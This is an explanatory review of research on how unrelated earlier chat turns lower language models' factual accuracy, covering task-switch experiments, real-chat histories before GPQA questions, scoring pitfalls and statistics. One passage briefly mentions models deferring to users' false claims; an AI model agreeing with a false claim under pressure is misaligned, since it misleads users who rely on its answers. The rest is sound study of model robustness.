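# How unrelated earlier conversation affects the factual accuracy of language models

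## What earlier turns do to a language model's input

A large language model is a neural network, trained on very large amounts of text, that takes a piece of text and produces a continuation. Chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini run on these models. Many people use the same chat to ask about a recipe, then a spreadsheet formula, then a date in history. Each exchange becomes part of the model's input for the next question, even if the two are unrelated. Researchers have tested whether unrelated earlier conversation makes factual answers less accurate, usually by asking the same question twice, once after the conversation and once in a new chat.

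The target question is the one whose answer the experimenter scores. The history is all the user and assistant messages that come before it in the model's input. The fresh-chat baseline is the model's accuracy on the same target questions with no history.

### How a chat becomes one input

A chat model retains nothing from a conversation between turns. *Using the Messages API*, Anthropic's guide for developers using its Claude models, calls the interface stateless, meaning that the developer's program sends the whole conversation again with every new message. OpenAI, the maker of ChatGPT, also describes each request to its models as "independent and stateless". Both companies offer to store the conversation on their own servers so that the developer doesn't have to resend it, but the model still has to process all of it. OpenAI bills every earlier token (a word or word fragment) in a stored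 conversation as input again.

Before a language model runs, software uses a template to join the whole chat into one sequence of tokens. Hugging Face, the company behind a widely used library for open models, describes the process in *Chat templates*. The chat starts as a list of messages, each with content and a role: user, assistant, or "system" for standing instructions. The template adds special markers to show who is speaking. It ends the sequence with a marker that opens a new assistant message, and the model continues from there, token by token. Without that last marker, the model may continue the user's message instead of replying to it. An earlier request for a recipe and a new, unrelated question are therefore parts of the same sequence, distinguished only by their position and a few markers.

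A model's input can hold text that the user never read. According to Anthropic's *Context windows*, recent Claude models by default keep the reasoning they produced before earlier replies, whereas most older ones dropped it. The input can also hold "assistant" messages that the model never wrote, because the interface accepts invented ones. Experimenters rely on this when they paste in someone's chat with a different model as the history and then ask the target question.

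### What an unrelated history ought to do

Gupta, Sheth and colleagues (2024), in *LLM Task Interference*, wrote the situation down formally. Let the history h consist of L turns, each a user message u and a reply r. The next reply is the one that the model rates most probable given the new message and the history together:

r(L+1) = argmax over r of P(r | u(L+1), h)

In words, the answer comes from P(answer | question, history). If the history has no bearing on the question, it should make no difference, and the answer should be independent of the history given the question:

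P(answer | question, history) = P(answer | question)

Taken literally, the equation is too strict. Someone who has written in Spanish for ten turns probably wants the eleventh reply in Spanish too, and a model that replies in Spanish violates the equation without making a mistake. For factual accuracy, it is enough to meet the weaker condition that the probability of a *correct* answer is the same with and without the history.

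That condition has to hold for each question, and average accuracy can hide cases where it doesn't. If a history turns ten right answers wrong and ten wrong answers right, accuracy stays the same even though twenty answers have changed. The flip rate measures these changes as the share of target questions whose answers go from right to wrong, or the reverse, when a history is added. It has to be compared with the flip rate between two fresh chats, because most chatbots pick their words partly at random and some answers will flip even without a history.

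An invented example will help with the rest. The target question is "In what year did the Suez Canal open?" The answer is 1869, and the model gives it correctly in a fresh chat. Now suppose three people ask the same question at the end of three different conversations:

- The first has been planning a holiday in Panama, and the assistant has mentioned that the Panama Canal opened in 1914. The model answers "1914".
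- The second has been designing an inscription and having years converted to Roman numerals. The model answers "MDCCCLXIX".
- The third has been struggling with a tax form, and the assistant has replied several times that it needs more information. The model asks which canal works the user has in mind.

All three replies are path-dependent: the model gives them after some histories and not after others. Only "1914" gets the fact wrong.

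### What counts as a benign digression

Each of these conversations is a benign digression, meaning earlier turns that are unrelated to the target question and contain no attempt to mislead. The Panama chat is a borderline case because it concerns a canal, but nothing in it helps answer the question, and nobody put it there to trick the model.

Much of the evidence on errors in long chats concerns models deferring to users' false claims, not the effect of unrelated conversation. If the Panama traveller had insisted that Suez opened in 1882 and the model had agreed, the error would be of this kind. A model could resist that pressure and still make factual errors after a chat about tax forms.

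Some related turns supply part of the task. In a sharded task, for instance, the user reveals the details of one problem over several turns. The model needs those turns to solve the problem, so its answer should depend on them, and a fair comparison with a fresh chat must put all the details into one message.

Some late questions are also harder because they depend on earlier turns. To answer "And when did the other one open?", a model has to look back and work out what "the other one" is. *When History Helps and Hurts* (2026) measured this effect in 13 models that handle images or other media as well as text. Median accuracy was 93.7% when the question and the material it concerned arrived together, and 72.3% when the model had to recover them through earlier turns. The drop is large, but it is weak evidence about digressions, because the models needed the earlier turns to answer.

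Many questions in real chats can stand alone. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, had a language model classify the turns in chat logs, and it judged 36.4% of them self-contained. Changes of subject are presumably rarer, because a self-contained question may still be on the same subject as the one before.

### Four changes at once

Adding unrelated turns changes the input in four ways, and they arrive together:

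- The input gets longer. Anthropic warns developers that accuracy and recall degrade as the number of tokens grows, an effect known as context rot.
- It now contains other subject matter: a second canal, a second date.
- It contains the model's own earlier replies. Huang and colleagues found that models lean on these too heavily, so that errors, inventions and habits of style spread from one reply to the next. In one real chat the user had asked for code using UMAP, a method for drawing complicated data as a flat map, and later wanted a rival method, t-SNE. With its earlier reply in the input, the model copied over a distance measure that belonged to the UMAP code and introduced a bug. With that reply removed, the t-SNE code was correct.
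- It suggests a role or a manner of speaking. Hugging Face gives the example of a model under instructions to talk like a pirate, which, when asked how many helicopters a person can eat, correctly answers none, in dialect. A conversation can also push the model's manner about with no such instruction (persona drift), and whether facts suffer when it does is a separate question.

These changes can affect the answer through two mechanisms. The first is attention, the operation by which the network combines information from across its input. It lets every earlier token influence the computation of the next one, so text about Panama can affect an answer about Suez. The second is the model's ability to learn a pattern from a few examples in its input, without any change to the network itself. Past questions and replies can therefore act as examples of what a reply should look like, even if nobody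 intended them to.

Some direct evidence supports the attention explanation. In *Lost in the Noise*, Lee, Jo and colleagues (2026) gave a small reasoning model simple arithmetic questions padded with irrelevant statistics, then compared its attention patterns on right and wrong answers. The model attended much more to the padding when it answered wrongly. This is a correlation, and the direction of causation is unclear. A model that is already failing to solve a question may attend more to the padding as a result, and attending to a sentence can also be part of how a model rules it out.

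Lee and colleagues also tried to separate the effect of subject matter from that of length. They sorted pairs of question and irrelevant text by how similar the two were in meaning. As similarity rose, accuracy fell and the models wrote longer chains of reasoning, but longer irrelevant texts did not lead to longer outputs. The researchers conclude that the models mistake similar text for useful text, and that length alone does not explain the drop in accuracy. This reading is reasonable, but their sample mixed random documents and chats with passages written to resemble the question, so the most similar texts were probably also the most deliberately confusing.

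Most experiments do not test the four changes separately. Pasting in a chat from another model adds length, unrelated subject matter and a particular style, but the replies in it only imitate the model's own. A drop in accuracy alone therefore does not show which change caused it.

### Wrong, unreadable or missing

Most scoring programs would mark all three Suez replies as errors, but the replies affect a user very differently. "1914" is wrong, and the user may repeat it in an essay. "MDCCCLXIX" is correct but in a format that a program checking for four digits cannot read, and it would puzzle the user only for a moment. The question about canal works is an abstention, meaning that the model gave no answer, and the user would have to send one more message.

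Published accuracy figures can count formatting failures as wrong answers. In *Evaluating the Sensitivity of LLMs to Prior Context*, Hankache, Acheampong and colleagues (2025) asked graduate-level science questions after long histories and reviewed the failures by hand. They found wrong choices, right choices in a format their program could not extract, and output that did not address the question, such as endless repetition. When the instructions appeared only at the start of a long series of quiz questions, formatting was the largest source of lost accuracy. Much of that loss does not indicate whether the model still had the science right.

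Formatting trouble can also make a history appear to improve accuracy. Gupta and colleagues counted unreadable answers separately, and with no history GPT-3.5 produced 18 of them on 222 multiple-choice questions about human ageing. A history that happened to demonstrate the right format could fix some of those and raise the score by up to eight points, without the model getting any more facts right.

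*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) shows abstention most clearly. Şenol gave models 48 sharded maths tasks, in which the user supplies the problem in pieces, and kept the user's messages the same with or without the model's own replies in between. Mistral-7B, a small open model, solved 17 tasks without its replies and 3 with them. With its replies present, it tended to keep responding that more information was needed even after the user had sent the last piece. Unlike a benign digression, that history was relevant to the task, but the tax-form example above follows the same pattern.

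### The early result on irrelevant sentences

This line of research goes back to a simpler experiment that involved no conversation. *Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context* (Shi, Chen and colleagues, 2023) added one irrelevant sentence to each of 100 school arithmetic problems that at least one of its prompting methods could solve. In one problem, Jessica is six years older than Claire, Claire will be 20 in two years, and the model has to work out Jessica's age now. The added sentence gives the age of Claire's father twenty years ago as a multiple of Jessica's, which doesn't change the answer of 24.

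"Large Language Models Can Be Easily Distracted by Irrelevant Context" tested models on math word problems with an irrelevant sentence added. The sentences came from templates that varied whether the topic matched the problem, whether the names overlapped, and whether the number was of a similar size. This produced 58,052 altered problems, and the paper tested 4,000 of them. The OpenAI model code-davinci-002, prompted to reason step by step, solved 95% of the original problems and 72.4% of the altered ones. Its accuracy was 63.1% when the added sentence was on the problem's own topic and 80.7% when it was on another topic, such as a person's shoe size.

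Shi and colleagues also reported that only 6 of the 100 problems were solved in every variant. This sounds worse than it is, because each problem had about 40 variants in the test. Even a model with an independent 99% chance of solving each variant would solve all 40 only about two-thirds of the time.

Telling the model to feel free to ignore irrelevant information raised accuracy from 72.4% to 77.8%, and taking the majority answer from 20 attempts raised it to 88.1%.

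It is unclear how far this carries over to chat. Every number in a school problem normally matters, so it is reasonable for a model to use the father's age. Earlier turns about a holiday are separated from the question by speaker markers, and nothing suggests that they are part of it. The models tested are also long out of date.

The basic finding has held up, however. *Implicit Reasoning Steering via Concept Chaining* (2026) lists later benchmarks that add distractors or controlled changes to problems, including GSM-DC, GSM-Plus and GSM-Symbolic. *DAGGER* (2026) found that models that reason at length before answering were more robust than ordinary ones, but they still lost 14 to 20 percentage points to distractors and used about five times as many tokens. *When Correct Demonstrations Hurt* (2026) added irrelevant numbers to problems for the older Llama 2 models and concluded that the scores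 could depend on following the answer format as well as on filtering out the distractors.

Lee and colleagues tested the effect of whole unrelated conversations instead of single irrelevant sentences. They placed randomly chosen real chats before questions from existing tests. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions, the score of Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro fell from 84.4 to 72.0.

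## A change of task in the middle of a chat

Lee and colleagues drew their chats at random, so their result doesn't show which kinds of earlier conversation lower accuracy. In an older experiment, presented at the language-processing conference EMNLP in November 2024, Gupta and colleagues filled each chat history with a single task, such as summarising news, and then asked a question from a different task. They tested GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and two small open models, Llama-7B (from the Llama 2 family) and Mistral-7B. All four are now several generations old, so the scores are mainly of historical interest, but later researchers have built on the design.

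### Six turns of one task, then another

The tasks came from five existing test sets: news articles to summarise, film reviews to label as positive or negative, tweets with a question about each, and two sets of multiple-choice questions, one on abstract algebra and one on human ageing. To build a history, the researchers drew up to six examples at random from one set and turned each into a user message and a reply. The replies came from the answer key rather than the model, so the model's earlier mistakes couldn't affect the outcome. The target question then came from another set, with its own full instructions.

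With algebra as the target, these were the relative changes in accuracy after six turns. (A relative change of -10% would take a model from 50% to 45%.)

| History | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 | Llama-7B | Mistral-7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (accuracy in a fresh chat) | 31.31% | 58.59% | 28.28% | 21.21% |
| News summaries | -10.37% ± 11.34 | -7.55% ± 4.54 | -19.33% ± 1.17 | -22.56% ± 7.32 |
| Film-review sentiment | +1.77% ± 3.81 | -9.21% ± 3.08 | -13.07% ± 4.56 | +12.24% ± 5.58 |
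| Questions about tweets | -14.14% ± 11.87 | -7.55% ± 2.65 | -12.28% ± 4.44 | -8.48% ± 5.95 |
| Other algebra questions | +16.19% ± 5.51 | +0.26% ± 3.12 | -1.41% ± 14.93 | +32.91% ± 12.08 |

Ten of the twelve changes of task lowered accuracy. In the clearest exception, Mistral-7B did better at algebra after labelling film reviews. In another version of the experiment, the models wrote their own replies in the history, and accuracy again fell after some changes of task but not others.

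### Ninety-nine algebra questions

The algebra set has only 99 questions with four options each, so guessing would get about 25 right. In a fresh chat, Mistral-7B got 21 and Llama-7B got 28, so both were already close to chance. Mistral's drop of 22.56% is about five questions, and its gain after film reviews is two or three. Some of these losses may be formatting failures. Gupta and colleagues found that GPT-3.5 and Mistral-7B were prone to such failures on multiple-choice questions after a change of task.

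The error ranges don't settle the matter, because they appear to give the spread between runs with different random seeds, and every run used the same 99 questions. Llama's ±1.17 after news summaries amounts to a third of one question, which is far too narrow to include the variation that comes from the choice of questions.

GPT-4 scored well above guessing, so its losses are more interesting. But an appendix to the paper gives a second set of figures for the same six-turn histories, apparently from a single run, and the two sets often disagree. GPT-4's 7.55% loss after news summaries becomes 0.00% in the appendix, and GPT-3.5's 14.14% loss after tweets becomes a 6.45% gain. The appendix percentages correspond to whole numbers of questions only if GPT-4's fresh-chat score was 58 in one comparison and 61 in another. That three-question difference in the baseline is nearly as large as the 7.55%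 loss, which is about four questions. GPT-4's loss after film reviews is better supported because it appears in both tables, at 9.21% in one and 13.11% in the other, or roughly five to eight questions.

### Film reviews and human ageing as targets

Accuracy hardly changed when the target task was to identify the sentiment of a film review. All four models started with an accuracy between 86% and 92%, and eleven of the twelve changes of task shifted it by less than 3% in either direction. The exception was Llama-7B, whose accuracy fell by 5.33% ± 0.22 after algebra.

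Llama's score fell by 4.7 percentage points from a high baseline, and Mistral's algebra score fell by 4.8 from a low one. Mistral's drop looks much larger at -22.56% only because that figure is relative to its baseline. The evidence for Llama's drop is much stronger, since its test had about 1,070 reviews and the drop amounts to about 50 of them.

The questions on human ageing come closest to plain factual recall. GPT-4 answered one to four more of the 222 questions correctly after each of the three changes of task. GPT-3.5's accuracy fell by 12.84% after tweets and 8.11% after news summaries, and Mistral-7B's fell by 11.38% after news summaries. These losses amount to as many as 19 questions, but both models' answers also tended to become unreadable, so it is hard to tell how much of the loss was missing knowledge.

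### Tau: how far the history displaces the fresh-chat answer

Accuracy needs an answer key, and nobody has one for live conversations. Gupta and colleagues therefore proposed a measure that does without, which they call task-switch sensitivity, or tau:

τ = E[ log ( P(r\* | u) / P(r\* | u, h) ) ]

As before, u is the question and h is the history; r\* is the model's most probable reply in a fresh chat. The ratio compares that reply's probability without and with the history, and E is the average over questions and histories. A value of zero means that, on average, the history has not changed the probability of the fresh-chat reply, and a positive value means that the history has made it less probable.

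Tau is a logarithm, so small values can represent large ratios. Llama-7B scored 9.91 on algebra after film reviews. If the logarithm is natural, the replies it gave in a fresh chat were about 20,000 times less probable (e^9.91) after the reviews, on a geometric average. Mistral-7B scored 0.83 with the same history, a factor of 2.3. The paper reports no tau for OpenAI's models because the researchers couldn't get the probabilities they needed.

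Llama lost only 13% of its correct answers despite the factor of 20,000, because tau depends on the exact wording of a reply. The probability of a reply is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, so if each token in a 50-token reply becomes 18% less probable, the whole reply becomes about 20,000 times less probable. For example, a model might answer the Suez question with "The Suez Canal opened in 1869" in a fresh chat, but with just "1869" after six one-word film labels. Tau could be very high even though both answers are correct.

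Conversely, a small change in probability can make the answer wrong. Suppose the model gives only a year, with a probability of 50% for 1869, the correct year, and 40% for 1914. If the history swaps these probabilities, the ratio is 1.25 and its logarithm only 0.22, but the most likely answer is now wrong.

Tau also doesn't account for whether the fresh-chat reply was correct. Llama got about seven in ten algebra questions wrong to begin with, and abandoning a wrong answer doesn't lower accuracy. The highest tau in the paper came from Llama answering algebra questions after other algebra questions, with no change of task. Tau was 31.51, a factor of nearly 50 trillion, but accuracy fell by 1.41%. The largest loss of accuracy on algebra was Mistral's after news summaries, where tau was just 3.13.

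The researchers tried replacing the fresh-chat answer with the correct one, which would track accuracy more closely but require an answer key. They kept tau because it was the only version that rose with the length of the history for both open models, which is a weak reason to prefer a measure. Tau is useful for detecting that a history has changed a model's output, but not for predicting errors.

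### Why some changes of task might hurt more

Gupta and colleagues tested two explanations. The first was the length of replies in the history. They report no correlation, but in their algebra results, both open models did worse the shorter the average reply was. This pattern could easily be chance, since there were only four kinds of history, one of them algebra itself, and it disappears when film reviews are the target task. The reported lengths also probably include the user's message, because the paper gives an average of 108 tokens for film-review replies, which should be a one-word label between two tags.

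The second explanation was that switching to a very different task should do more harm. There was no accepted way to measure how different two tasks are, so the researchers asked four chatbots to rank the tasks by similarity and used the ranking that three of them agreed on. Film reviews ranked as least similar to algebra, yet they did the least harm of the three tasks. The researchers found only a weak correlation between dissimilarity and harm in some settings, and concluded that the harm depends on the model as well as on the pair of tasks.

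They also ran a control with no particular task in the history. Llama-7B and Mistral-7B each generated random exchanges, which the researchers placed before the target questions. Accuracy didn't change on film reviews but did on algebra, most of all for Llama. The researchers conclude that the losses come mainly from the change of task and not from unrelated text as such. This fits the film review results, where there was little loss to explain, but not Llama's algebra results, which random text also made worse.

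### Later studies on newer models

Changing the subject of a chat while keeping the task helps separate the effects of the two. Hankache and colleagues did this in 2025, in a companion to their experiment with real chats, by placing multiple-choice questions on history, law and similar subjects before graduate-level science questions in the same format. GPT-4o scored 52.4% with no earlier conversation and 35.5% after 64,000 tokens of these questions when the instructions appeared only at the start. It scored 51.0% when the researchers repeated the instructions just before the target question. For Google's Gemini Flash, the three scores were 47.6%, 12.8% and 43.8%. A long run of questions on other subjects therefore did little harm as long as the model had fresh instructions, which Gupta and colleagues always supplied.

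*Multimodal Task Interference* (Kawarada, Ishigaki and Takamura, 2026) is the most direct follow-up to their experiment and adds images. It tested GPT-4.1-mini and three open models on six tasks, three with text alone and three with images. The history again contained correct answers, with one, three or five examples. Every test was repeated with five random draws on up to 1,000 questions per task, a much more reliable sample than the earlier 99 algebra questions.

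Kawarada and colleagues, however, compare a history from another task with a history from the same task, not with a fresh chat. Both inputs then contain earlier turns, but same-task examples usually help, so the measured loss combines any harm from the switch with the loss of that help. This choice of baseline can turn a gain into a loss. In the older figures, Mistral gained 12.24% on algebra after film reviews and 32.91% after other algebra questions. Measured against the second result, the first is a loss of about 16%. Kawarada and colleagues found almost the same loss for GPT-4.1-mini, 15.7% on mathematics questions after three film reviews. That figure doesn't show whether the model did worse than it would have in a fresh chat.

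Scores fell much more when the task switched from text to images than when it switched from images to text. After five text-only examples, scores on image tasks fell by between 19% and 43%, depending on the model. After five image examples, scores on text tasks fell by between 1% and 8%. The paper opens with an invented example of the less harmful switch, in which a model that has been captioning pictures is asked for the capital of France and apologises for not finding the image.

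The largest drop, 62.6%, occurred when GPT-4.1-mini went from mathematics questions to short questions about pictures. Part of the drop came from a change in style. The expected answers were a word or two long, but after the mathematics history the model's average answer grew from 1.69 words to 3.69. In one case it replaced "yes" with "Yes, the leaves are large", which the scoring doesn't accept. Other changes were more substantive, such as "playing catch" instead of "soccer". The researchers suggest that long stretches of text overwhelm the models' visual processing, but they don't separate this effect from the change in style.

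They also sorted the task switches by whether the two tasks needed similar reasoning. A mismatch in reasoning made no significant difference for any model, but a mismatch in answer format hurt GPT-4.1-mini after three or five examples. This again suggests that the form of the answers matters.

Chen, Huang and colleagues (2025) ran a small test of long factual answers in *KnowMT-Bench*, a benchmark of questions on medicine, finance and law. They took 85 questions that GPT-4o had answered well in a fresh chat and replaced the turn before each question with a different one. Factual quality was highest when the new turn was correct but unrelated, lower when it was unrelated and false, and lowest when it was false and on the same subject. This ordering is more informative than the difference from the fresh-chat score, because questions selected for good first answers tend to score lower on a second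 attempt even when nothing has changed.

Coding agents, which edit and test software over many steps, now often work on several tasks in one session. *Switch-SWE* (Chang, Ma and colleagues, 2026) tested seven agents on 200 programming tasks, each done either straight through or interleaved with four other unfinished tasks from the same software project. Interleaving cut the share of tasks solved by 11.5 percentage points on average, and by at least 6 points for every agent. Unlike a model answering a stray question about Suez, the agents had to return to a half-finished task and remember what it required. Chang and colleagues found two recurring problems in the logs. Agents lost track of their progress, which is a failure to use relevant history, and they mixed up the requirements of different tasks, which is closer to the interference that Gupta and colleagues were looking for.

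## Real, unrelated chats placed before graduate science questions

Hankache and colleagues, all at the British bank NatWest's AI research group, used real conversations as the history, which is closer to ordinary use than one task repeated six times. Their study is the most direct test of whether harmless, unrelated conversation lowers accuracy.

The target questions were the 198 in GPQA Diamond, a multiple-choice set covering biology, physics and chemistry. The set includes only questions that experts answered correctly and most non-experts got wrong. Each question has four options, so random guessing would score about 25%.

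The histories came from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of about a million conversations between members of the public and various chatbots. The researchers put 4,000, 16,000, 32,000 or 64,000 tokens of these chats before a final message containing the instructions and the question. They ran every combination three times, each time shuffling the answer options, drawing new chats and changing the random seed. They tested a smaller and a larger model from each of three companies: Claude 3 Haiku and Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Flash and Pro, and GPT-4o mini and GPT-4o. All six date from 2024 and are now well behind the best models.

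### Losses by model

The table gives percent accuracy by history length in tokens. The last two rows are averages calculated from the published scores. The bottom row comes from a control in which the researchers replaced the chats with shuffled passages from *Moby-Dick* and *Frankenstein*.

| Model | No history | 4,000 | 16,000 | 32,000 | 64,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku | 36.5 | 36.5 | 33.2 | 35.4 | 35.2 |
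| Claude Sonnet | 41.2 | 37.5 | 36.7 | 38.2 | 38.4 |
| GPT-4o mini | 45.1 | 41.2 | 40.6 | 39.6 | 39.2 |
| Gemini Flash | 47.6 | 41.2 | 42.1 | 43.9 | 42.1 |
| GPT-4o | 52.4 | 45.3 | 46.1 | 45.1 | 45.8 |
| Gemini Pro | 54.5 | 54.5 | 48.8 | 50.2 | 48.1 |
| Average, real chats | 46.2 | 42.7 | 41.3 | 42.1 | 41.5 |
| Average, novels | 46.2 | 46.5 | 44.6 | 44.9 | 44.8 |

All six models did worse after 64,000 tokens of chat than with no history. GPT-4o lost the most, 6.6 percentage points or about 13 questions, and Claude Haiku lost the least, 1.3 points or two to three questions. As a share of each model's fresh-chat accuracy, averaged over the two longest histories, the losses ranged from 3.5% for Haiku to 13% for GPT-4o. (The paper's text puts the Gemini models at 12%, but its own table works out at just under 10%.)

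Larger models were no more robust than smaller ones, and Claude Sonnet lost more accuracy than Haiku. But Haiku had less accuracy to lose, because it started only 11.5 points above random guessing. At 64,000 tokens it lost about 11% of that margin, compared with 24% for GPT-4o and 29% for GPT-4o mini. Haiku still lost the least by this measure, but its lead was smaller than in raw points.

Most of the accuracy loss occurred within the first 16,000 tokens of history. GPT-4o had already lost its seven points at 4,000 tokens, and Gemini Pro lost nearly all of its six between 4,000 and 16,000. Quadrupling the history beyond that length made almost no difference on average. Hankache and colleagues suggest that a short history is enough to change a model's low-confidence answers, while even a long one leaves its high-confidence answers intact. That would explain why the loss levels off early. If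 so, models should miss much the same questions at 4,000 tokens as at 64,000, but this can't be confirmed from the published averages.

The novels lowered scores by an average of 1.5 points at 64,000 tokens, compared with 4.8 for the chats. At 4,000 tokens, four of the six models scored slightly higher with the novels than with no preceding text. Length alone therefore explains less than half of the loss from the chats in these models, although blank padding would test this more directly. The novels also differed from the chats in format, because they were presented as one block of text with no turns or assistant replies.

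Those replies are a weakness of the experiment, because they came from three open models from 2023 that were weaker than the models under test: Vicuna-33B, Llama-2-13B-chat and MPT-30B-chat. GPT-4o was therefore given thousands of words of mediocre answers marked as its own, and it may have imitated their quality. In a real chat, the earlier replies would be its own. They would probably be better, though it might repeat its own mistakes more easily. Hankache and colleagues acknowledge that they could have used each model's own answers, and say they gave every model the same replies for consistency.

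Some users in the sample may also have been trying to mislead or provoke the chatbot, since the only cleaning the researchers describe is removing empty messages. That probably has little effect on the average, but it means the result covers whatever people type into a public chatbot, not only ordinary requests.

### The 73% drop

The paper's abstract leads with a much larger drop, of up to 73%. That figure comes from a separate experiment with quiz questions, in which Gemini Flash's score fell to 12.8% when the instructions appeared only at the start of a long series of questions on other subjects.

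A model with no knowledge of science should still get about 25% by guessing, as long as it names an option in the required form. Gemini Flash scored 12.8%, so if it was guessing, only about half of its replies can have been in that form. If it knew as much as it did in a fresh chat, the share was closer to a quarter. Claude Sonnet (19.0%) and GPT-4o mini (20.5%) also scored below 25%.

The hand review of failures supports this, since formatting was the largest problem. Models sometimes used LaTeX, a markup language for mathematical text, when the instructions called for a different format. This surprised the researchers, because every quiz answer in the history followed the correct format and should have served as an example. They think a long history weakens the effect of the instructions at the top.

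Repeating the instructions just before the target question recovered most of the lost accuracy. Averaged over the two longest histories, GPT-4o mini's loss shrank from 56% to 8%. Claude Sonnet's accuracy at 64,000 tokens rose from 19.0% to 36.2%, not far below its fresh-chat score of 41.2%. The benefit seems to come from having the instructions close to the question rather than from giving them twice. After 16,000 tokens, Gemini Flash scored 44.3% with the instructions in both places and 44.1% in an extra run, listed in the appendix, that apparently had them only at the end.

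The subject of the quiz questions mattered too. When they were about science, Gemini Flash's score fell only to 34.0%, even with the instructions at the top. Hankache and colleagues think the models favour continuity of subject. Another possibility is that science examples show a model how to format an answer to a science question, while after law examples it uses its usual formatting, including LaTeX. The gap between the science and law histories nearly closed when the instructions were next to the question, which fits the formatting explanation better.

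None of this can explain the results with real chats in the same way, because in those tests the instructions always came right before the question. Some of the loss could still come from formatting, since the paper doesn't give counts of unreadable answers for each condition. The 73% figure is a poor guide to how unrelated conversation affects a model's knowledge, and the 3.5% to 13% range is better to cite for that purpose.

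Unreadable answers can distort a GPQA score even without any earlier conversation. *The Metanym Game* (2026) describes a run in which a limit of 2,048 tokens per reply cut off many of Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers. The scoring program couldn't read 103 of the 198 replies and marked them wrong, so the model scored 41%. Of the 95 readable replies, 82 were correct, or 86.3%.

### What 198 questions can show

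A score on a limited number of questions is an estimate of how the model would do on all questions of that kind. With accuracy p on n questions, the standard error of the estimate is

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

GPT-4o scored 52.4% on 198 questions in a fresh chat, with a standard error of 3.5 percentage points and a 95% range of about 7 points either way. The difference between two such scores on separate sets of questions has a standard error of about 5 points and a 95% range of about 10 points either way. All six losses in the table are smaller than 10 points.

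This is too pessimistic because each model answered the same 198 questions with and without the history. A question that is too hard for a model lowers both scores equally, so it cancels out. How much cancels depends on how many answers changed between right and wrong, and a paired calculation needs results for each question, which the paper doesn't report. Averaging three runs also removes some of the randomness.

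The spread between those runs helps answer the narrower question of whether a model really did worse on these 198 questions. GPT-4o's standard deviation was 1.9 points without a history and 1.3 points after 64,000 tokens, so the standard error of the difference is √((1.9² + 1.3²)/3), or 1.3 points. Its loss of 6.6 points is five times as large. Claude Haiku's loss is about the size of its standard error and could easily be noise. These ratios are rough because three runs are very few for estimating a spread. GPT-4o's loss is probably real for these questions, but the runs don't show whether it would be 2 points or 10 on a new set.

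The agreement between the models is stronger evidence than any one score. If histories had no effect, each model's score would be as likely to rise as to fall, and the probability of all six falling would be (1/2)⁶, or 1 in 64. But the six results aren't independent, because the models answered the same questions after the same chats, and models from one company share much of their training. Counting each company once gives 1 in 8, which is weak evidence.

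Lucky fresh-chat scores are also unlikely to explain the drop, because they would have made scores after the novels look lower too, and the researchers found little change there. The results are good evidence that real chats lowered accuracy on this test by a few points, but weak evidence for any ranking of the models by robustness.

### Reasoning models

The models of 2024 answered more or less at once. Most leading models now produce a long chain of reasoning first, which might help them to set irrelevant text aside. The experiment by Lee and colleagues, which placed real chats before GPQA Diamond questions, is the closest thing to a replication on models of this kind. For each question they sampled 20 conversations at random from WildChat, a collection of ChatGPT logs, and in a separate condition 100 random documents. They report these scores:

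| Model | No history | Random chats | Random documents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 84.4 | 72.0 | 72.0 |
| DeepSeek-R1-0528 | 81.6 | 76.7 | 76.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 79.0 | 72.3 | 71.3 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.2 | 65.9 | 75.3 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B-Thinking | 71.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| Qwen3-4B-Thinking | 66.7 | 59.6 | 39.9 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 30.0 | 17.3 | 17.4 |

All seven models lost accuracy after random chats, by 9 points on average, nearly twice the loss in the earlier experiment. Formatting explains less of the loss here, because Gemini 2.5 Pro rechecked answers that the first scoring program marked wrong and could accept correct ones in an odd format. It couldn't give credit for missing answers, however. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B scored 17.3%, again below what guessing would achieve, so it must often have failed to answer the question.

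The scoring method is a little unclear. Lee and colleagues say they replaced plain accuracy with pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts is right, and used k = 8 unless a benchmark had its own value. With eight attempts at a four-option question, pure guessing would succeed 90% of the time. The scores are far below that, so k was probably 1 here.

The random documents lowered most of these models' accuracy at least as much as the chats did, but the novels did not. The documents were encyclopaedia-style passages from a question-answering test, so a model might treat them as supplied for a purpose, which is unlikely with a novel such as *Moby-Dick*.

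Rodionov, Garipov and Yakushev (2026), in *Reasoning Shift*, tested newer models on the same 198 questions, but with a much shorter history of one unrelated problem. Each problem came with its own instructions. In another condition, they put 64,000 tokens of Shakespeare's plays before the question, labelled as old data. The scores are averages of two runs, and the last column gives how much the length of the model's reasoning changed after one earlier problem.

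| Model | No history | One earlier problem | Shakespeare | Reasoning length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 89.6 | 88.7 | 89.6 | -74% |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 85.1 | 83.8 | 82.1 | -62% |
| Gemma 4 31B | 84.1 | 78.5 | 82.6 | -63% |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | 81.6 | 73.2 | 78.0 | -58% |
| gpt-oss-120b | 78.3 | 72.5 | 57.6 | -58% |

Again every model did worse after the earlier problem, although a one-point loss, like Gemini 3 Flash's, is only two questions. After the Shakespeare text, gpt-oss-120b dropped more than 20 points and the other models dropped between zero and four, so plain text of this length can lower the accuracy of some models.

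The change in reasoning length is much more consistent than the change in accuracy. To find out why the models stopped sooner, Rodionov and colleagues examined Qwen3-32B on competition maths problems. When Shakespeare was placed before the problem, the model reached its first candidate answer after 12% fewer tokens, but the checking that followed shrank by 36%. They then took nearly finished chains of reasoning, cut off the last 64 tokens and let the model continue. With only the problem in its input, the model ended its reasoning within the next 64 tokens in 21% of cases. With 16,000 tokens of Shakespeare before the same problem and reasoning, it did so in 46% of cases, so the irrelevant text itself made the model more likely to stop.

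The model also rated its confidence in identical reasoning higher when unrelated material came first. The researchers read the chains by hand and found no sign that it had misunderstood the task. In a few cases it briefly considered whether a maths problem came from *Coriolanus*, concluded that it didn't, and continued.

Less checking is a plausible cause of errors, but it can't be the only factor. Gemini 3 Flash cut its reasoning the most and lost almost no accuracy, and it may have been checking far more than it needed to.

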